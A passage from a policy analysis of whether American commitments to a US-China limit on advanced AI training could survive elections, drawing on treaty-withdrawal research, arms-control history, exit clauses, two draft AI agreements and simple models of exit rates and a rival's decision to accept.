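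Schmidt then took the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty, and compared how the treaty's other members and non-members behaved before and after the exit. Over the next seven years, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the country that had left. Non-members did not change their behaviour significantly, even though they knew about the exit. The decline was greater when the exit attracted more attention, and after exits from security and economic treaties it extended to agreements on other subjects.

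Schmidt concludes that governments learn mainly from what happens to them, since countries outside an agreement would also have reacted to a withdrawal if trust depended only on general reputation. By that logic, China's trust in the United States would suffer more from the US exits from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, which China had joined, than from the US exit from the ABM Treaty, which it had not. Schmidt also cites the legal scholar Laurence Helfer's suggestion that leaving an agreement openly, rather than staying and cheating, may signal respect for the rules.

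A loss of 7.9% is significant but far short of a boycott. The data end before Trump's first withdrawal and exclude two-party treaties, such as one the United States and China might sign, so they are only a rough guide to the likely scale of the reaction.

Research on international organisations supports this. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that countries that left an organisation had worse political risk ratings afterwards and that other states became less likely to sign treaties with them, though the material losses were limited on average. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), by the same researchers, counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or only three or four a year worldwide. By some calculations, governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half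 of those that leave come back.

The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, twice and returned twice, and it is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Other governments can adapt to this and keep the agency running while the United States is absent. The same pattern would be much harder to accept in a two-country limit on AI, because the race could resume each time the United States left.

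### What Beijing says and what it signs

China's foreign ministry has criticised many American withdrawals. When Washington announced its latest departure from UNESCO in July 2025, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said this was not how a responsible major country should behave. In 2019 another spokesperson, Hua Chunying, said the United States was leaving the INF Treaty to seek a one-sided military advantage. China gives up nothing by making such statements, and they support its claim to be the more dependable power. China was itself content to stay outside the INF Treaty, and it refused American proposals for three-way talks on nuclear arms.

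On AI, Chinese complaints are more about American motives than American elections. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), published shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, reports a worry in China that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead. When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown and tighter controls on chip-making equipment, Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy to hold China back. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, was "not that optimistic" about getting beyond a statement of principles and thought that progress might need "some accident or crisis".

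An official who thinks the present president is using the deal to win has a different doubt from one who fears that the next president will abandon it. A fixed term or a Senate vote would do little to reassure the first official.

Some of China's complaint is bargaining. China has often asked the United States to relax its chip controls before it would talk about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government told ChinaTechNews that Beijing may no longer feel the need to tie AI talks to chip controls, because Chinese companies have released impressive models since April. If the complaint fades as China's position improves, it was probably a demand for chips as well as a sign of distrust. China's concern about losing control of AI looks more sincere, since Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not be allowed to keep improving themselves without human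 involvement.

China's agreements with Washington are better evidence of what it believes about American promises. It signed a trade deal with Trump in January 2020, after he had left the Iran deal and the INF Treaty and given notice that the US would leave the Paris Agreement. In December 2024, five weeks before Trump returned to office, it renewed a science and technology agreement with the Biden administration for five years. Chinese officials would have had little reason to renew it if they thought an election made American promises worthless, though the agreement required few sacrifices.

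The trade truce of autumn 2025 did not require China to trust any American promise for long, because China could restore its own export controls if Washington broke the truce. That October, China's commerce ministry complained that the United States had introduced a series of new restrictions within weeks of talks in Madrid. China had by then announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and each side agreed to suspend some of its newest measures for one year.

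China was similarly willing to set up the AI dialogue in September 2026, which conceded nothing it could not take back. None of this proves that China would accept a one-year pause on training, where a mistake could be harder to reverse than a lapse in trade. But China seems willing to make short-term deals with the United States while keeping some means of retaliation, which suggests that it has not given up on American promises.

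### What Moscow says and what it offers

Russian officials have used harsher language. They called the United States *nedogovorosposobny*, roughly "incapable of keeping an agreement", when a ceasefire in Syria collapsed in 2016.

Russia still signed the Moscow Treaty five months after Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and it signed New START eight years later. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in New START, which ended any prospect of resuming inspections, but said Russia would keep to the limits on warheads. In September 2025 he offered to observe those limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally accepted the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

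Putin's offer was for one year and depended on American conduct that Russia could partly check by satellite. He had other reasons to make it, including the cost of an arms race during the war in Ukraine. Russia's complaints about broken promises also deserve somewhat less weight because Russia was secretly violating the INF Treaty while it made them.

Iran had the strongest grievance, since it was complying with the nuclear deal when Trump withdrew from it. It still opened talks with Trump's officials in April 2025, but the talks ended when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran that June. North Korea's leader signed a joint statement with Trump in June 2018, five weeks after the US exit from the Iran deal, but kept his nuclear weapons. Distrust seems to have made rivals ask for guarantees, prefer reversible steps and keep whatever they could not easily rebuild, but it has rarely stopped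 them from signing agreements with Washington.

### The argument that China is the one to doubt

Many Americans think the question should be whether rivals would keep their commitments, not whether the United States would. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, that the United States would obey an AI agreement and China would not.

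Dodge and Hochberg argue that American companies would more or less follow a treaty's rules because US courts would enforce them, whereas the Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies did not. China, which they consider behind in the most advanced models and in hardware, would gain from any slowdown that only the United States observed. They compare this with German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet violations during the Cold War. The other powers knew about the German violations and did nothing, so even detecting violations may not be enough.

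Rivals also think inspectors would have little to examine. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an outsider could count. Existing hardware controls already have gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of public tenders found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

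The argument about domestic law is strong, and it could be extended to whistleblowers. An American company that hid a forbidden training run would need a large staff to keep quiet, and any of them could go to a reporter, a court or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer has no comparable outlet. The history of chemical weapons shows the difference that openness can make. The United States missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final 2012 deadline for destroying its stockpile, said so, and finished in 2023 under international inspection. Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed its stockpile. The British government says Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury the next year.

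American institutions can still fail to prevent cheating. The CIA kept a small stock of shellfish toxin after Nixon ordered such weapons destroyed, and Congress did not learn of it until 1975. An AI treaty would also need a statute, and a president willing to enforce it, before the courts could do what Dodge and Hochberg expect of them.

A bigger limitation is that Dodge and Hochberg claim only that American institutions ruled out cheating "while agreements were in effect". The record of arms treaties largely supports this, but China would also want to know how long an agreement would last. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and to deny the technology to China as broadly as possible. A Chinese official who read their article might well conclude that the United States would honour a limit, but that influential Americans would press the next president to end it.

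### China's own record

Dodge and Hochberg's arms control examples are German and Soviet. For China they rely mainly on trade, where the evidence is mixed. Under the January 2020 deal, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that it bought none of the extra amount, although the pandemic would have made the target hard to reach in any case. At the World Trade Organization, China has usually changed the measures that judges ruled against, though sometimes only narrowly. The United States has never fully complied with a 2005 ruling on online gambling, and it has blocked the appointment of new appeal judges.

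A promise about hacking is a closer parallel to a promise to limit AI, because violations are secret and hard to attribute. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal business secrets through computer networks for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but in November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. China denied it, and the agreement had no inspectors to settle the question.

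China's long-term promises can also weaken without an election. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised to preserve Hong Kong's way of life for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2017 its foreign ministry called the treaty a historical document that no longer had practical significance, and in 2021 Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of it. China has also openly suspended talks with the United States. It suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

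China's record on arms control is thin. It has never accepted a treaty limit on the number of its nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, so nobody knows how well it would keep one. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first and has kept that promise, but it has never fought a war that would test it. The United States has decades of experience with inspections and numerical limits, while China would be learning to work with them under the most demanding agreement either country had ever signed.

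American officials would also have trouble knowing whose promise they were getting, because several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI. Americans who took part in earlier talks told ChinaTechNews that their counterparts tended to repeat prepared points. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the party may set up a central group on AI. That would help, because such groups are often chaired by Xi and can commit the agencies below them.

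### Why open exit and secret violation need different remedies

China's main risk is that the United States will openly withdraw, while the main American risk is that China will falsely claim to comply, and these risks do not offset each other. When a country withdraws openly, its rival knows at once that the limit is ending and can restart its own work. The harm then depends on how far ahead the departing country gets before its rival catches up. A country that is unaware of a secret violation keeps holding back, and its loss grows until it finds out.

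The speed of detection therefore matters a great deal. If a forbidden training project takes six months and inspectors have the same chance *d* of finding it each month, the chance that they find it before it finishes is 1 − (1 − *d*)⁶. That is 47% if *d* is 10%, and 88% if *d* is 30%. When a government withdraws from a commitment openly, rivals know on the first day, so better inspection cannot improve detection.

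The two risks call for different remedies. The United States would want inspectors, records of where the chips are, protection for whistleblowers and an agreed response to a confirmed breach. These would guard against secret violations but would not stop a president from lawfully giving notice of withdrawal. China would want protection against an open exit, through a long enough warning, a penalty for leaving and the ability to resume its own work quickly, though none of this would reveal a hidden data centre. Because the two governments need different things, they have something to trade. China could accept more intrusive inspection than it would like in return for terms that delay or penalise an American exit.

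Each risk also increases the other. Russia's secret missile gave Trump his best reason to leave the INF Treaty, and an American president who suspected China of cheating on an AI agreement would face the same pressure to leave, even if the suspicion was wrong. China could reduce the risk of an American exit by letting inspectors see enough to disprove a false accusation.

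## Permanent pledges, fixed terms and exit clauses

The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, and either party could withdraw with six months' notice. New START had a fixed term and expired at the end of it. A few agreements have no exit clause. These terms are in the last articles of a treaty, which attract much less attention than the limits themselves. In an AI pledge, those articles would determine how many future American administrations China had to trust, and how much warning it would get if one of them decided to withdraw.

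### What "permanent" means in treaty law

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out the general rules for ending treaties. China joined it in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, although the State Department accepts that many of its rules bind all countries as customary law. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012), states may write any exit rules they like into a treaty but must then follow them. Under Article 54 of the convention, a party can leave in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. A government that tries to leave in some other way remains a party and is in breach if it stops meeting its obligations.

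"Unlimited duration" therefore means only that a treaty has no expiry date. Most arms treaties of this kind let a party withdraw under a supreme-interests clause, first used in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In other fields, Helfer notes, governments can usually leave without giving a reason. A government leaving an arms treaty must give one, but it usually decides for itself whether its reason is sufficient, as Bush did in 2001.

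A treaty is more permanent if it has no exit clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention then forbids a party to withdraw on its own, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the party must give 12 months' notice. This vague test was a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the convention, had proposed separate lists of treaties that a country could leave, such as trade deals and alliances, and treaties that would continue indefinitely, including peace and disarmament treaties. His colleagues could not agree on the lists. A ban on superintelligence looks most like a disarmament treaty, so if it had no exit clause, a government that wanted to leave would have a weak legal case.

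The rule has had some effect. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause, the UN Secretary-General replied that leaving required the consent of every other party. North Korea seems to have accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted a long-overdue report that the treaty required. But the United States has ignored the same rule. In 2005 George W. Bush's administration left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes over foreign prisoners' access to their consulates. The court had recently ruled against the United States in a case brought by Mexico. The protocol had no exit clause, and the administration did not give the 12 months' notice that Article 56 requires even where it permits an exit.

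A government could also argue under Article 62 that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that the most likely case would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. That argument would be hard to win, because negotiators of an AI limit would discuss outsiders at length and could hardly claim not to have foreseen them. When Hungary made a similar plea to abandon a treaty on Danube dams, the International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997, partly because advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseeable.

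Leaving out the exit clause would make an American withdrawal illegal without making it much harder to carry out. It would also make the treaty harder to ratify, since senators in 1999 wanted assurances that the country could leave the test ban. China might still value the omission, because a president who openly broke the law would probably face worse diplomatic consequences than one who gave proper notice. But that added deterrent is probably not worth the lost votes in the Senate.

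### How often governments leave themselves a way out

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. This is surprising, since governments would seem to have most reason to want a way out of security agreements. Helfer cautions that most of the sampled agreements are between two countries, so the figures may not describe treaties among many countries well.

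An agreement without an exit clause can still have an end date, as two-thirds of the treaties in another of Koremenos's samples did. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found only 13 agreements, about 6% of her sample, that had no exit clause, no end date and no clause for suspending obligations in an emergency. Governments rarely sign an agreement that they cannot leave, suspend or outlast, and they would probably not make an exception for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

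Exit clauses are partly a form of insurance. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons they might encourage governments to join: a government can leave if circumstances change, and a long notice period protects it from a partner's sudden exit. Legal obligations continue in full during the notice period, and the departing government can cancel its notice before it takes effect. North Korea did this in 1993 after announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

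The most common notice periods are 12 and six months. The main nuclear treaties usually require only three or six months, perhaps because governments wanted to be able to respond quickly to a military threat. For the United States, a longer notice period raises the chance that a new president will take office before the exit is final. If a president gave notice at a random moment, a 12-month period would run past an inauguration one time in four, and a four-month period one time in 12. A president determined to leave can time the notice to avoid an inauguration, so the real protection is smaller.

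### How New START ran out

New START came into force on 5 February 2011 with a ten-year term that could be extended for up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed on the full five years on 3 February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). This was two days before the original term ended and two weeks after Biden took office. Trump's first administration had held out for a broader deal. The Senate had approved the extension clause with the rest of the treaty in 2010, so Biden did not need another vote.

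The treaty did not provide for a second extension. Legally binding limits after February 2026 would have required a new agreement, and probably another 67 votes in the Senate. Putin offered to observe the old limits informally for one year, which would have avoided that problem. Trump initially showed interest, but Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) reports that no formal negotiations followed, and that Moscow said it no longer knew whom in the administration to approach. In an interview published on 8 January, quoted in Arms Control Today's *Trump on New START* (2026), Trump said, "If it expires, it expires." He promised a better agreement, preferably one that included more countries.

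Negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month understanding just before New START's deadline (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026), but nothing came of it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without legal caps for the first time in more than half a century (PBS, *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire*, 2026).

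Trump only had to leave an offer unanswered for New START to end. If the treaty had been of unlimited duration, he would have had to give notice, cite extraordinary events and take responsibility for the decision. He thought he could get something better and was in no hurry, but he does not seem to have been especially hostile to the treaty. A permanent treaty could have survived a president with that attitude, whereas a fixed-term treaty is extended only if both governments want an extension at the same time.

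The treaty had problems besides its end date. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, also objected that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. A president could have cited either objection as a reason to withdraw from a permanent treaty. Still, the expiry ended rules on sharing information and a regular forum for resolving disputes. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, expects that losing them will lead each side to plan for the worst.

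Neither country rushed to build. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said six days after the expiry that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. But each country's restraint now depends on what it expects the other to do. DiNanno pointed out that the United States could deploy warheads it had in storage, and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could load extra warheads faster if the two countries began to race. An expiring AI limit would raise the same worry about data centres already in use for permitted work.

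No replacement is in sight. China's ambassador for disarmament said in February that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that when the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

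The United States kept its side of New START for the whole 15 years. The White House changed parties three times in that period, and no president gave notice of withdrawal. A rival that relied on American compliance until the end date would therefore have been right.

Expiry has also been harmless when both sides wanted to continue. The START treaty of 1991 expired in December 2009, and its replacement took effect 14 months later. In the meantime, both governments said they would act in the spirit of the expired treaty, and they largely did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 for 25 years. In 1995 its members made it permanent under a clause in the original text that required only a majority vote. A treaty between two countries cannot use majority voting, because either country can block a renewal.

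### Two draft agreements on AI

Two detailed proposals for limiting AI take opposite approaches to duration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which Biden's order required companies to report.

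At a workshop in July 2026, Finke presented a proposal that borrows the idea of a cap on computing power but focuses on how the cap should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, then up to two more if the parties agree |
| How the limits can be relaxed | The United States, China and any other members of an executive council agree unanimously | A new organisation proposes conditions during the five years, and the parties decide whether to accept them |
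| Scheduled review | Every three years | At the end of the term |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | Four months |
| Duties of a country that leaves | Hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment | None proposed |
| After it has left | Members may still act against it, in the last resort by force, if it tries to build superintelligence | Not specified |

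Both plans are meant to restrict AI only temporarily. Scher and colleagues expect a halt of possibly decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. If the parties disagree about whether that time has come, the ban continues under Scher and colleagues' draft, while Finke's agreement ends after five years, or after seven if the parties can at least agree on an extension.

The two notice periods protect different countries. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months to give the remaining members time to make sure the departing country could not build dangerous systems. Finke worries about the country that needs to leave. He imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction on record took about four months, so members bound by a longer notice period could lose their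 lead before they were free to respond. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods in the Koremenos and Nau sample.

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American exit on four months' notice would alarm China, which would have little time to prepare before the race resumed. He concedes that the case for such short notice would weaken if members could predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, and he would drop the right to leave altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the number and size of warships and gave its members no general right to leave before the end of 1936. That example supports a fixed term better than it supports lasting restraint, because Japan gave notice in December 1934 and the treaty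 ended on the earliest date its terms allowed.

Scher and colleagues would place duties on a departing country that go beyond anything they found in earlier treaties. Their draft agreement covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. A country that left would therefore have to give up almost all the hardware its AI industry ran on, including chips it had been using lawfully, which would leave it worse off than if it had stayed.

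If the United States obeyed that clause, China would have little to fear from an American withdrawal. But a president who believed that the country's supreme interests were in danger would be unlikely to surrender its AI hardware before leaving. If the danger came from a hidden foreign project, complying would weaken the United States against the threat that prompted its withdrawal. Private companies own most of the chips, so the president would also need legal authority to take them and would probably have to pay for them. Refusing to comply during the notice period would breach the agreement, and the draft's last resort against such a breach is sabotage or an attack. That threat might deter a small country, but China would be much more reluctant to use force against a nuclear power.

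Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They list stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips.

Finke's draft places fewer demands on a country that leaves, but its end date creates other problems. Developers who expected no extension could spend the last years of the term preparing for a race, and companies would know exactly when to lobby against renewal. Five years is also longer than a presidential term, so the pledge would always have to last through at least one inauguration. If the text allowed a two-year extension, a president could probably agree to it without another Senate vote, as Biden did with New START. After seven years, either country could end the limits by refusing to renew them.

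### How long a permanent pledge might last

The record of past treaties allows a rough estimate of how long an American pledge without an end date would survive. Let *h* be the exit rate, the chance per year that the United States leaves an agreement still in force. If *h* stays the same every year, the chance that the pledge lasts *T* years is about

e^(−*hT*)

The simplest estimate of *h* is the number of American exits divided by the total years the treaties have bound the country. Nyarko's figures mostly concern routine agreements, so arms control treaties are a better guide to a burdensome limit. The next table lists seven that have no end date today, with years counted to early December 2026 for those still in force.

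| Treaty | What it forbids or limits | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile | Missile defences | October 1972 to June 2002 | 29.7 |
| INF | Ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | June 1988 to August 2019 | 31.2 |
| Limited Test Ban | Nuclear tests except underground | Since October 1963 | 63.2 |
| Outer Space | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Since October 1967 | 59.2 |
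| Non-Proliferation | The spread of nuclear weapons | Since March 1970 | 56.8 |
| Biological Weapons | Developing or keeping biological weapons | Since March 1975 | 51.7 |
| Chemical Weapons | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Since April 1997 | 29.6 |

The United States left two of the seven treaties, which had lasted about 61 years combined. Based on those two alone, the exit rate is 3.3% a year, and a pledge with that rate would have a 19% chance of lasting 50 years. Based on all seven, which total about 321 years, the rate is 0.6% a year and the chance is 73%.

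The first estimate is biased against the United States because it counts only treaties that the country left. These two treaties are still worth examining because they resemble an AI limit more than the others do, in that they kept the United States from building weapons it came to want.

The second estimate has the opposite fault. The five surviving treaties mostly forbid things that the United States had little wish to do. The 1963 test ban let it keep testing nuclear weapons underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets it keep its arsenal while stopping most other countries from building one, and Nixon had renounced biological weapons before the convention banning them existed. These promises may have lasted because keeping them required little sacrifice. A smaller problem is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an end date until 1995. Leaving out its first 25 years lowers the estimated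 chance of lasting 50 years from 73% to 71%.

The exit rate depends more on which treaties are counted. The Open Skies Treaty also had unlimited duration, and the United States left it in November 2020 after almost 19 years. Including it gives three exits in about 340 combined years under these treaties.

| Treaties counted | Exit rate per year | Chance of lasting 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
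|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM and INF only | 3.3% | 97% | 85% | 72% | 19% |
| All seven | 0.6% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 73% |
| The seven and Open Skies | 0.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 64% |

Even with a perfect list of treaties, two or three exits are too few to estimate the exit rate precisely. For two exits in 321 years, a standard 95% confidence range for the annual exit rate runs from below 0.1% to 2.2%, which puts the chance of lasting 50 years between 32% and 96%. The one-year figures barely change with the method, so the evidence for trusting a short pledge is much firmer than the evidence for or against trusting a long one.

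The assumption of a constant exit rate is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Neither missile treaty ended in its first 25 years, and both ended after changes in technology or in other countries' forces had made them more of a burden. With AI, the burden could grow within a few years. If the exit rate started at 1% a year and rose steadily by one percentage point a year, a pledge would have a 99% chance of lasting one year, an 84% chance of lasting five, 55% for ten, 11% for 20 and almost none for 50. The rate could also fall if experience convinced both parties in Washington that superintelligence was too dangerous to build, much as biological weapons lost whatever appeal they once had.

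An AI ban would require the United States to give up far more than the five surviving treaties have. The missile treaties are therefore the better comparison, and a 50-year ban would probably end early.

### When a rival should accept

An American promise that will probably fail within 50 years can still be worth accepting for China. That depends on what China would gain while the promise held and what it would lose if the United States left.

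Let *b* be China's yearly gain from mutual restraint, and *L* its loss if the United States leaves first. Let *D* be the value to China of refusing the deal and continuing to race, and *r* the rate at which it discounts the future. In each year of the agreement, China gains *b* and runs a risk *h* of losing *L*, for an expected net gain of *b* − *hL*. The agreement may have ended by any later date, and China values later gains less, so a gain *t* years ahead has a weight of e^(−(*r* + *h*)*t*). Adding up all future years gives the value of accepting:

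*V* = (*b* − *hL*) / (*r* + *h*)

China should accept if *V* is greater than *D*. Rearranging that condition gives the highest exit rate it can tolerate:

*h* < (*b* − *rD*) / (*L* + *D*)

As a purely illustrative example, if *b* is 10 units a year, *r* is 5%, *D* is 40 and *L* is 160, the limit is (10 − 2) / 200, or 4% a year. If *L* fell to 60, the limit would be 8 / 100, or 8%. Both limits are above the 3.3% exit rate of the two missile treaties, so China should accept a permanent pledge at that rate, even though the pledge would have a four in five chance of ending within 50 years.

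The result depends heavily on the size of the loss, *L*. At an exit rate of 3.3% a year, China should refuse once *L* exceeds about 203, or roughly 20 years of gains from restraint. If Chinese leaders believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all the others, they might put *L* at 2,000. The highest exit rate China should accept would then be about 0.4% a year, which is lower than every estimate in the table.

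Reducing the loss can therefore be as useful as making the United States more reliable. In the example, cutting *L* from 160 to 60 has the same effect on China's decision as halving the exit rate. A longer notice period would reduce the loss, and so would letting China keep enough chips and researchers in permitted work to resume quickly. Negotiators can write such terms into an agreement, but they can't control future American elections. However, if China were better prepared to resume, it could also leave more easily, which would worry Washington.

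China's decision also depends on *D*, the value of refusing. If China expected to win the race, *D* could be so large that *rD* exceeded *b*, and China would turn down even a promise that was certain to last. With the numbers above, this happens once *D* reaches 200. The American record would then have no effect on the decision, and if China complained about that record, it would really be objecting to the deal.

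This model leaves out several things. China could also leave, without waiting for an American exit, which makes accepting safer than the formula implies. On the other hand, *h* and *L* are likely to rise together, because the advances that would make an American exit more tempting would also make it more harmful to China. Governments can also choose a weaker limit instead of refusing. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) uses an economic model to show that less initial cooperation is best when a country might leave. Doubts about American elections might therefore lead to a higher cap on training rather than to no agreement.

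For a temporary pledge, the calculation also includes the value of China's position on the day the pledge expires. If that equals the value of refusing today, the length of the term makes no difference, and China should accept a pause under the same condition as a permanent pledge. A short term does help if the exit rate and the loss from an exit are both lower in the early years, before the gains from breaking the limit have built up. Suppose that *h* is 1% and *L* is 60 during a one-year pause, with the other numbers unchanged. China should then accept if its position at the end is worth at least 33 units, compared with 40 for refusing. It could therefore lose a little ground to American preparations during the pause and still be right to accept.

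The two governments would have to renew a one-year pause repeatedly to make it last, and New START shows how easily a renewal can fail. If each renewal had an 80% chance of success, the pause would have only a 41% chance of lasting five years, even if neither government left early. A permanent pledge with the exit rate of the missile treaties would have an 85% chance of lasting that long. To match it, each of the pause's four renewals would need a 96% chance of success. If the governments needed only a year, a pause would be more credible. If they needed about five years, they might do better with an agreement that had no end date, even if neither expected it to last for 50.

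## Ways to make a pledge outlast an election

A president who signs a lasting limit on AI can leave behind laws and physical arrangements that make it hard for later presidents to abandon. Some of these mainly address type shift, the chance that a new government wants something different. Others address power shift, in which breaking the promise becomes more rewarding as the technology improves.

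| Device | Problem it mainly addresses | Could governments use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by both parties | Type shift | Yes |
| A criminal law that mirrors the treaty | Type shift | Yes |
| A bar on withdrawal without Congress | Type shift | Yes, but no court has ruled on one |
| Agencies and companies with a stake in the limit | Type shift | Yes, though they take years to grow |
| Matching steps that each side can reverse | Power shift | Yes |
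| Inspection and chip tracking | Power shift | Inspectors could start now; most remote methods are immature |
| AI chips held in third countries | Both | Yes, given a willing host |
| Assets in escrow | Both | Yes |
| Chips that need keys from several states | Both | No |
| AI systems built to follow treaties | Both | No |

### Five mechanisms for showing restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest distinguish five ways the United States could reassure its rivals. Four impose costs, and the fifth removes the option of breaking a pledge. The costs differ in when they fall and in whether a government can avoid or recover them by keeping its word.

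| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The government avoids the cost | A loss of reputation for breaking a public pledge |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Money spent on mobilising troops |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | The government recovers the cost | A deposit that a third party holds |
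| Foreclosure guarantees | No cost needed | The government has no other choice | AI systems that cannot help with an attack |

An aggressive government will match any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept. Let *c* be a government's loss if its rival starts a preventive war, *G* the gain an aggressive government expects from using its lead, and *s* the sacrifice a government makes now to look restrained. Suppose the rival trusts any government that makes the sacrifice and attacks any that does not. A restrained government gains nothing from domination, so it makes the sacrifice only if *s* ≤ *c*. An aggressive government ends up with *G* − *s* if it makes the sacrifice and −*c* if it refuses, so it makes the sacrifice unless *s* ≥ *G* + *c*. No sacrifice is therefore both small enough for the restrained government to accept and large enough to deter the aggressive one, and instalment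 costs fail for the same reason. If *c* is 10 and *G* is 50, the restrained government will sacrifice up to 10 and the aggressive one up to 60.

Hand-tying and reducible costs can work without revealing which kind of government is in office, because a large enough loss makes both kinds keep the pledge. Hand-tying can also reveal the kind of government in one unusual case, where an aggressive government is so afraid of leaving its lead unused that it would rather fight at once. Patell and Guest doubt that the loss of reputation alone would be large enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A deposit does not depend on voters, but it too has to exceed *G*.

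Foreclosure guarantees, which would make AI systems refuse certain requests, would be the most reassuring option if they worked. But nobody can yet make a system refuse reliably, and a rival would struggle to check that every American system had the guarantee. A system that is itself harmless might also help design a dangerous successor.

For the near term, Patell and Guest propose combining weaker measures. Regular diplomacy would give rivals fresh evidence of what each new administration wants. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a larger say before a first strike and end the "waived" status that lets the Pentagon tell only a few congressional leaders and staff about its most secret programmes.

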